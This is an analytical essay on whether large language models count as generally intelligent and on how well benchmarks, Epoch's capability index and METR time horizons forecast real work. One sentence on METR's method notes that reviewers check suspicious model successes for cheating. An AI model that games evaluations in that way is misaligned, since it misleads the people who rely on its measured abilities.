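Much of the comment argues that intelligence doesn't require several things that models are said to lack. On this view, asserting falsehoods doesn't rule out intelligence, because people have false memories. Neither does lacking a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. An oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if, like models, it acted only when asked. A chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a year, so models can be intelligent even though they need far more data than a child.

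Philosophers who replied in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* thought some of these answers were too hasty. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals, so his case doesn't show that a system could be generally intelligent without either. Daniel Story noticed that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it anthropocentric to count human tasks that involve movement. If the definition covers almost all human cognitive tasks, excluding those that involve movement needs a better reason than avoiding anthropocentrism.

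The phrase "a human" is also ambiguous. Chen says that no individual can do everything, and concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether something is intelligent. A brilliant lawyer who can't do algebra is still intelligent, and by the same reasoning so is a model with a few serious weaknesses. But forecasters use "AGI" to mean a system that can do nearly all intellectual work, which the lawyer can't. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to the comment, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Someone could accept everything Chen and his co-authors say about intelligence and still think AGI in the forecasters' sense was years away.

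### A machine that only looks up answers

The classic objection to judging intelligence by behaviour alone comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Suppose a huge team of programmers writes down every typed conversation that could fit in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible, then stores them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. After the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

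The machine would give a sensible answer to anything the judge typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a person who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know the method, we can't judge the person's skill from the brilliant moves.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. This rules out only some processes, such as looking up ready-made replies, so a model could still be intelligent without having human-like inner processes. If we met Martians who wrote good novels and scientific papers, finding out that their minds worked differently from ours would be a poor reason to call them unintelligent.

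The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, worked out how long a conversation such a machine could sustain, using the figure for the entropy of English that comes from Shannon's guessing game. At about one bit per character, there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of n characters, so every additional character doubles the size of the table. Physicists' estimates put the information capacity of the universe at no more than about 10¹²⁰ bits. Shieber generously raised this to 10²⁰⁰, which gives

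n ≈ log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 670 characters

or about 140 words. At normal speaking speed, a table as large as the universe would run out of answers in less than a minute.

That limit is still too high, because the machine has to retrieve each answer in time to give it, and no signal travels faster than light. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) accounts for this and lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

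The same arithmetic applies to language models. If GPT-3 stores each of its 175 billion parameters in 16 bits, it has 2.8×10¹² bits of storage, and log₂ of that is about 41. As a lookup table, it would run out of storage after 41 characters, or about eight words. It can hold much longer conversations, so it must be using a more compact method than storing every conversation.

Block had anticipated this objection and answered that the machine only needs to be logically possible. That is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to behave sensibly. But Chen and his co-authors can treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence without defining intelligence that way, so it matters a great deal to them that no real machine could work like Block's. Tim Maudlin, replying to the comment, argued that language models show that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being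 larger than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Shieber's argument infers a general ability from success in some conversations, which works only if the judges choose conversations at random from all the possible ones. If they did, a machine that could handle no more than half of all conversations would have about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of handling more than three-quarters of a sample of 1,000. But real judges mostly ask familiar kinds of questions, and benchmarks mostly contain them too. So even if a system that passes can't be a complete lookup table, it could still be one that has learned a great many common patterns and fails on unusual ones.

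### Does knowing how a model works settle the matter?

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and his co-authors treat people and models as black boxes. We have no rival explanation for human intelligence, but people designed language models, and Vannacci believes that statistical token prediction is enough to explain what the models do. In Vannacci's view, showing that a machine was intelligent would require behaviour that its known mechanism couldn't account for.

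Nothing that we completely understood could meet this standard. If neuroscientists someday explained all human behaviour by the firing of neurons, people would still be intelligent. "Predicting tokens" describes only what pretraining rewards. It doesn't explain, for example, why one model can solve an equation and another trained the same way can't. Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says researchers still lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged.

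The philosopher Edward Feser makes a related argument by comparing AI to stage magic. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he says that a magician's methods can produce only an imitation of magic, however convincing the trick. Similarly, he argues, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, never to their meaning, so better programs produce only better imitations of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

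We know a magician isn't doing magic because we can explain the trick and because real magic would break the laws of nature. Real intelligence wouldn't break them, since human brains are physical too. Feser has independent philosophical reasons for thinking that no physical process is enough for thought, but someone who doesn't share them has little reason to accept the comparison. A reader of Feser's post asked whether there is anything a computer could never do because it only simulates intelligence. If there isn't, Feser could be right about conscious understanding and forecasts of what AI will do wouldn't change.

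Experiments on how models reach their judgments are more useful. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus describe one in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to the *Nature* comment. People and models rated the reliability of news sources, and they often gave the same ratings using different criteria. When the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models answered confidently even when told in the prompt that the evidence was uncertain.

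Test scores are weak evidence about a model's inner processes, partly because most tests record only the final answer. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors go further, concluding that similar behaviour is no evidence of whether the underlying processes support general intelligence. Their own example suggests that behaviour can be evidence, because they found the difference between models and people by looking at more of it, such as how confidence changed with the evidence. A benchmark could measure this too.

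### Fluent language without the rest of thought

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues argue in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024) that it is a mistake to treat fluent language as good evidence of thought, even in people. It can seem like good evidence because people who speak fluently about a subject usually know something about it. The paper distinguishes formal linguistic competence (knowledge of a language's rules and patterns) from functional linguistic competence (the ability to use language to do things in the world). Functional competence also draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

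In the human brain, these abilities are largely separate. The areas that process language respond very little when people do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to speak and understand language, can still calculate or play chess. Mahowald and colleagues thought that language models had largely mastered formal competence but were much less consistent in functional competence.

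Their distinction helps explain why low loss is uncertain evidence of reasoning, since predicting most tokens depends mainly on formal competence. The brain evidence undermines the inference that a model that writes like an intelligent person also thinks like one. But the distinction doesn't show that a model trained on language can't reason, and many later benchmarks have tested mathematics and science directly.

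### Skill or the ability to learn?

The chess master who needed ten years and the one who needed only one are equally skilled. François Chollet would still call the faster learner more intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In a simplified form,

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

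If two chess programs reach the same standard, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but their efficiency differs by a factor of up to 10,000. On this view, as Krakauer summarises it, benchmarks measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data. Ilić and Gignac reached a similar conclusion after finding a strong general factor in an analysis of 591 models. They proposed calling this factor "artificial general achievement" because the scores resembled accumulated knowledge and gave little evidence of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

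Language models seem to do badly by Chollet's measure. According to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on a child-sized amount of text, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly 10,000 times as many. But children also see, touch and move, and their brains come from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Chollet's formula counts inborn knowledge in the denominator, but nobody knows how to measure evolution's contribution in words. It may be fairer to ask how much data a trained model needs to learn something new.

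Chollet designed the ARC tests, now called ARC-AGI, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules rely on basic ideas that most people have, such as counting, symmetry and objects. Each puzzle uses a different rule, so memorising answers shouldn't help.

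For several years, language models did very badly on the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, passing the 85% target set for a prize. This was strong evidence that such models can handle an unfamiliar rule. But o3 had trained on many of the public puzzles, which counts as experience in Chollet's formula for intelligence, and a person doesn't need hundreds of attempts. The organisers have since released harder versions.

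A high ARC-AGI score is also a poor predictor of some kinds of usefulness. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on two versions of the test with users' preferences on LMArena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. Users often didn't prefer the model with the higher ARC-AGI score, and the scores didn't track performance on question answering, extracting information or programming. They take this as a reason to stop measuring models by their intelligence. Chollet could reply that models have already practised those tasks extensively, so we shouldn't expect a test of learning to predict how well they do them.

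Whether learning efficiency matters for AGI depends on the work. A model that has trained on a million tax returns can prepare another one without being a fast learner. For a job that changes every month or depends on how a particular company does things, there may never be enough training examples. Chen and his co-authors can reasonably say that slow learning doesn't reduce the skill a model already has, but a system that has to do nearly all human work would often need skills it doesn't have yet.

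### Ten abilities and one total

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make the comparison with people more specific. In Krakauer's summary, they define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Like Freiesleben, they started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. They chose ten abilities and tested each with several kinds of tasks. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

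| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but it would be a mistake to extend a line through the two scores to predict when the total will reach 100. GPT-5 already had full marks in two abilities, so further progress there could not raise the total. It had gained nothing in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, and the prediction would hold only if these started to improve.

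The equal weights are also a choice. Averaging lets strength in one ability make up for the lack of another, but in some work that isn't possible. A person who could never remember anything from one day to the next would struggle in most jobs, even if they were very good at mathematics. If we multiplied the ten scores together, so that every ability was essential, both models would get zero.

Developers can work around some of these gaps by having a model read a long record of earlier conversations each time it answers, or search through notes it has saved. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't count them as long-term memory, because the model rereads the information instead of learning from it. The distinction matters to an employer only if the workaround fails. Notes may be enough to remember a client's address, but writing down everything an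 experienced colleague has learned about handling that client is much harder.

The ten abilities come from research on people and may not be the right ones for machines. But researchers can use them to break a vague claim of human-level cognition into separate claims they can check. GPT-5, for example, could fairly be described as human-level in mathematics but clearly not in long-term learning.

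### Following the rules of an invented language

Even a high score on a test doesn't show whether a model used the meaning of the question or only familiar patterns of words. For *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues designed tasks in which relying on meaning and relying on word patterns lead to different answers. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, co-author of the octopus argument, and other researchers. Zimmerman and colleagues tested a strong version of the stochastic parrot idea, that superficial patterns, such as which words tend to appear together, can explain everything a model writes.

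Researchers described fictional languages in ordinary English and asked models to use them, without giving any examples. The languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones. Such a language might, for instance, put every sentence in reverse order and mark whether the speaker saw the event or only heard about it. A model that relied on common English word sequences would then answer incorrectly, so to answer correctly it would have to represent what the rules say.

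The tasks were of three kinds. The first tested whether a model behaved differently when a prompt only mentioned a rule than when it told the model to follow it. The second tested whether a model could ignore a similarity in meaning that would normally matter. The third required translations that kept the relations between the parts of a sentence but looked completely different. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a version of Llama not trained to follow instructions, and Qwen with and without written-out reasoning. They collected 50 answers per rule from each.

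For every rule, at least one model showed clear evidence of following it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. This is good evidence against the strong version of the parrot idea, which claims that models never follow unfamiliar rules, because one clear case is enough to refute it. It also makes the octopus argument less convincing as a prediction about behaviour, since the models applied new rules they could have learned only from the prompt.

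But the results varied considerably between models, and familiar patterns still strongly influenced what they wrote. Zimmerman and colleagues say their findings aren't evidence of human-equivalent understanding. Based on their method, they also warn that "benchmark success can come without construct validity." In ordinary English, the meaningful answer is usually also the statistically likely one, so a model can get it right by relying on either meaning or likelihood. Most benchmarks don't separate the two as these tasks do.

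### What do the mathematical results of 2026 add?

By the time Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the *Nature* comment, models had solved several open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. In their reply, they considered whether models had begun to do original mathematics. Citing Terence Tao, they answered that the solutions mainly came from quickly searching and recombining existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open only because few people had worked on them. One contributor to Leiter Reports similarly thought there were strong theoretical reasons to believe that models only interpolate between things they have seen. Another replied that models' training data is so varied that it is hard to define what would count as interpolation.

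The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 can't be explained in the same way. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years, so it hadn't stayed open through neglect, and Claude had no earlier proof to copy. Claude's contributions to the search, including the suggestion that Alpöge describes as crucial, refute the claim that models can only recombine what they have read. Every proof recombines known definitions and rules of inference in a new way, so if "recombination" is used broadly enough to include proving the Riemann hypothesis, it doesn't describe a limitation.

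The result also bears on the third level of evidence in the *Nature* comment, which requires revolutionary breakthroughs. In February, the argument Chen and his co-authors made didn't depend on models having reached that level. By the end of the year, a model had contributed to a discovery that almost no person could have made. Alpöge guided the search, though, so the proof is evidence of what the two could do together.

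One important proof is weaker evidence than it may seem that models match people across a wide range of tasks. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because nearly everything that matters is written down and a computer can check every step, so a model can make many attempts and keep what works. Other kinds of work depend more on knowledge that people don't record. A contributor to Leiter Reports notes that models asked to decide legal cases behave more like law students than like judges. The models learned from published decisions, which often omit some of the judges' real reasons. Even a model that surpassed every mathematician could therefore lack some of what an experienced judge knows.

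The proof is even weaker evidence about learning on the job. A mathematician who had worked through a problem of that size would approach the next one differently. Claude's parameters don't change while it searches for a proof, so what it learns is available later only if someone saves it in notes or Anthropic uses it in later training.

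## How well have benchmark trends predicted later abilities and real work?

A forecaster can use test scores without settling whether models think as people do. It would be enough if past scores predicted later ones and later scores predicted how well models do useful work. The first condition could hold without the second, because scores could follow a predictable trend on a test unrelated to anyone's job.

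### Forecasts of test scores

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, organised a contest to forecast the record scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. That month, Google announced its model Minerva had scored 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters had predicted a similar score for 2025, and even that forecast had seemed surprisingly high to Steinhardt.

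They also underestimated progress on MMLU, expecting 57.1% when the record reached 67.5%. They were nearly right about a video-recognition test, and slightly too optimistic about recognising images altered to fool the model (70.4% expected, 66.6% achieved). Minerva's developers trained a language model further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common of many answers. Nobody could have predicted that combination by extrapolating from earlier MATH scores.

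Surveys of AI researchers show a less consistent pattern. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded two surveys that asked when AI would reach 32 milestones. In the 2016 survey, the median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. In the 2022 survey, nine milestones came earlier than the median date and none came later, although AI had already reached some of the nine when the researchers answered. The typical date moved three years later between the surveys, as if many respondents were choosing a reasonable-sounding number of years from the present instead of a date. The median date for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal moved earlier, from 2066 to 2037. Even 2037 looks far too cautious, since Williams reported that Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

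Some forecasts for 2025 were too aggressive. In ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, an AI safety researcher recalled finding reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year. Such progress might have meant that by August, models could complete half of the software tasks that take people eight hours. GPT-5 reached that success rate only on tasks that take people a little over two hours. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted a similar shortfall on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. *AI 2027* had forecast a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, but the record was about 75%.

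The next large error was in the opposite direction. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast how long a software task the best model could complete half the time at the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by year-end, and Cotra raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

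Forecasts of language models' scores have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it, and the largest errors have been underestimates. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, since people are more likely to write about a forecast that went badly wrong. It also doesn't justify always predicting faster progress than the trend implies. At the start of 2025, doing so would have produced a worse forecast than extending the old trend line.

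### One index from many benchmarks

A trend on a single benchmark ends when models approach full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks so that the trend can continue. It assumes that a model with capability C will score approximately

1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where a measures how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Fitting all the capabilities and difficulties together makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose one model beats a second on an old benchmark, and a third beats the first on a new one. The fit can then rank the third above the second. Epoch AI chose the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point has no direct meaning in terms of work.

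According to an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174, above the trend. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes a little over four months.

One release is weak evidence that the trend has changed, especially because a model's score can be revised. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, three points below the other Epoch figure. The difference may come from refitting the index with additional results. Lee also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167, although GPT-6 Astra had the higher overall score.

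Stronger evidence of acceleration comes from models that Anthropic had not released. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used the company's internal data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that 2026 brought a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

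### How METR measures a time horizon

Cotra's forecast used a more intuitive scale, the time people need for a task. METR introduced this scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the inventors, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 4 hours 50 minutes. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so this doesn't mean the model works for nearly five hours.

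According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Some tasks have no reliable times, and METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

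The model then gets tools, such as the ability to run programs, and attempts each task six times. Most tasks have an automatic scoring rule, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies that k is about 0.81. On an eight-hour task, the formula gives GPT-5 a 26% chance.

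That chance is an average across tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who gave it the same task repeatedly would therefore often see the same outcome every time.

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more long tasks. The estimated doubling time over the whole period barely changed, at 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. ryan_greenblatt had already estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025.

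METR soon began to run out of difficult tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described an updated set of evaluations. The new set has much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

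### How reliable is the trend?

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. When many professionals fail a task, the times of those who finish understate its difficulty, and therefore understate the horizon of a model that can do it.

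If METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest professionals, their quick times would make those tasks look too short. This error would grow as models reached harder tasks, which would bias the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not check whether this happened without more data from METR.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian estimated the relation from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Once models can do the two-minute tasks, they will soon do the 30-minute ones too, which looks like a burst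 of progress on METR's chart.

The small number of tasks is another limit. METR (2026) had only about 230, ranging in length from one second to between 20 and 30 hours. METR says that uncertainty from the choice of tasks often amounts to a factor of two in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate rested partly on 19 tasks longer than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

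### When would a model complete a month-long task?

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

At 131 days per doubling, this takes 498 days, which gives a date of June 2027 for a 50% success rate.

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate on month-long tasks. METR finds that 50% and 80% time horizons grow at similar rates, so the same doubling time can be used for both. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon. If that ratio also holds for Claude Opus 4.6, reaching 80% success on tasks of a given length would take about 2.5 more doublings than reaching 50%. The logistic curve implies that reaching 99% would take about 8.1 more doublings than reaching 50%.

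| Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | February 2028 | June 2029 | July 2032 |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | June 2027 | May 2028 | May 2030 |
| 110 days (tenfold growth a year) | March 2027 | December 2027 | September 2029 |

The dates span more than five years, even though every row starts from the same model and uses the same task length. They also depend on the starting estimate of 12 hours; across its confidence interval, the 131-day trend gives 50% dates from July 2026 to November 2027.

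The 99% figures are especially uncertain. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result. Even the 80% figures depend on the choice of curve. METR found that reasonable alternatives could cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double their 80% horizons. If both changes applied in full, the 80% horizon would be only 1.8 times shorter than the 50% horizon. On the 131-day trend, models would then reach a given horizon at 80% reliability less than four months after reaching it at 50%, instead of nearly eleven.

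### What does a month of software work have to do with AGI?

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while AGI would have to do nearly all intellectual work. METR agrees that the horizon doesn't carry over directly to other fields. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but different horizons, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The similar growth supports using the trend as evidence of general progress, but the range of horizons makes it harder to give a date for AGI. A field whose horizon is 100 times shorter than software's and grows at the same rate would be 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years and five months on the 131-day trend.

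Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, because they come with complete instructions, don't depend on other people and have answers that a program can check. METR accepts this as well. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would often need less time. In a 2025 follow-up, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from real open-source projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR reviewed by hand was good enough to use without further work. The problems included missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

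There is also no agreed horizon at which a model would count as AGI. METR says even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and have no exact measure of success. Cotra doubts that horizons longer than a few weeks mean much. Debugging one program is hard to divide among several people, but a year-long project usually consists of many shorter pieces. If AI managers could divide the work and keep good enough records, models that could handle 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size.

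Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. The choice of threshold greatly affects a forecast. On the 131-day trend, the 50% horizon reaches 80 hours around the end of January 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in September 2028. The horizon data don't show which of these thresholds, if either, is right.

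### Do higher scores mean faster work?

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI made software developers faster at their own work. It recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked for an average of five years on the open-source projects in the trial. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

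The result applies to the models of early 2025 and to experts who knew their code unusually well. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new participants took 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the estimates probably understated the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the tasks where AI helped most were less likely to be included.

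METR avoided that problem in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. So the newer model did help people with a realistic task, but models are strongest on tasks like this one, where the result, running time, is easy to measure.

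### Which kind of work?

In autumn 2025, two benchmarks of paid work gave very different impressions of the same generation of models. One of them, OpenAI's GDPval, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their work, such as drafting a legal brief, and other experts compared the models' work with the professionals' without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's on nearly half of the tasks. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% on the same measure for GPT-5.2.

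The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI systems on 240 complete projects from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game design. The typical project had taken a person more than ten hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the system's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best system at release, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects. GPT-5 met it on 1.7%, whereas it scored roughly 40% on GDPval.

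Both results are valid because the benchmarks test different kinds of task. In GDPval, the model receives the relevant files and produces one deliverable, while the Remote Labor Index requires a finished project, often with several kinds of file that must fit together. A freelance animation with one broken scene fails, even if the rest is good. Depending on which benchmark they used as evidence of "economically valuable work", forecasters could have reached nearly opposite conclusions about how much was left to automate.

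Epoch AI made the most direct comparison by giving models its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather the context and use the necessary tools, and evaluators judge its work by the standards they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the employee standard.

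Meeting 65% of the requirements isn't the same as completing 65% of the tasks, because a research plan with a good question and a clear budget might meet most of its requirements and still be useless if it relies on data that doesn't exist. The results come from one small research organisation, but they are good evidence against reading a record ECI score as a sign that a model can replace an employee.

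OpenAI measured how its agents did on work that its researchers had given them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 report, estimates that in October the agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on code for running finished models.

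These are real tasks, but they aren't a fixed test. As researchers learn what agents can do, they may stop giving them tasks they can't do, which would raise the success rate even if the models didn't improve. Or they may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something different?

If tests of paid work measured a separate ability, a model could be excellent at exams and poor at work, and forecasters would need to track exam and work scores separately. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for such an ability in the scores of 421 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic, including GDPval and a test of customer service in banking. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve.

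Zhu first applied factor analysis and found that one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. This factor was closely related to release date, and removing the effect of date lowered its share by 14.9 percentage points. The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, even after that adjustment.

The second analysis predicted each benchmark's scores from those of the other eleven. On the economic benchmarks, using three factors instead of one reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where a benchmark's total variance is 1. So a single general ability doesn't fully explain the scores, but the extra factors add only a little. The three factors also predicted the academic benchmarks better, and the advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, so this isn't evidence of a separate ability specific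 to economic work.

In the study, a model that ranks high on academic tests will usually rank high on economic ones, which is why a single index is often good enough for forecasters. But the study compares benchmarks only with other benchmarks and includes no workplace results. Epoch AI's six models could also have finished in exactly the order the ECI predicts while all falling short of the employee standard.

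### Is the gap between tests and work closing?

Models are getting better at real work. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in seven months. In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate his own job with AI, and it failed every task. By October, the best models met about two-thirds of the requirements on a larger, different set of tasks. But test scores also rose over this period, so improvement at work doesn't by itself show that the gap between the two is narrowing.

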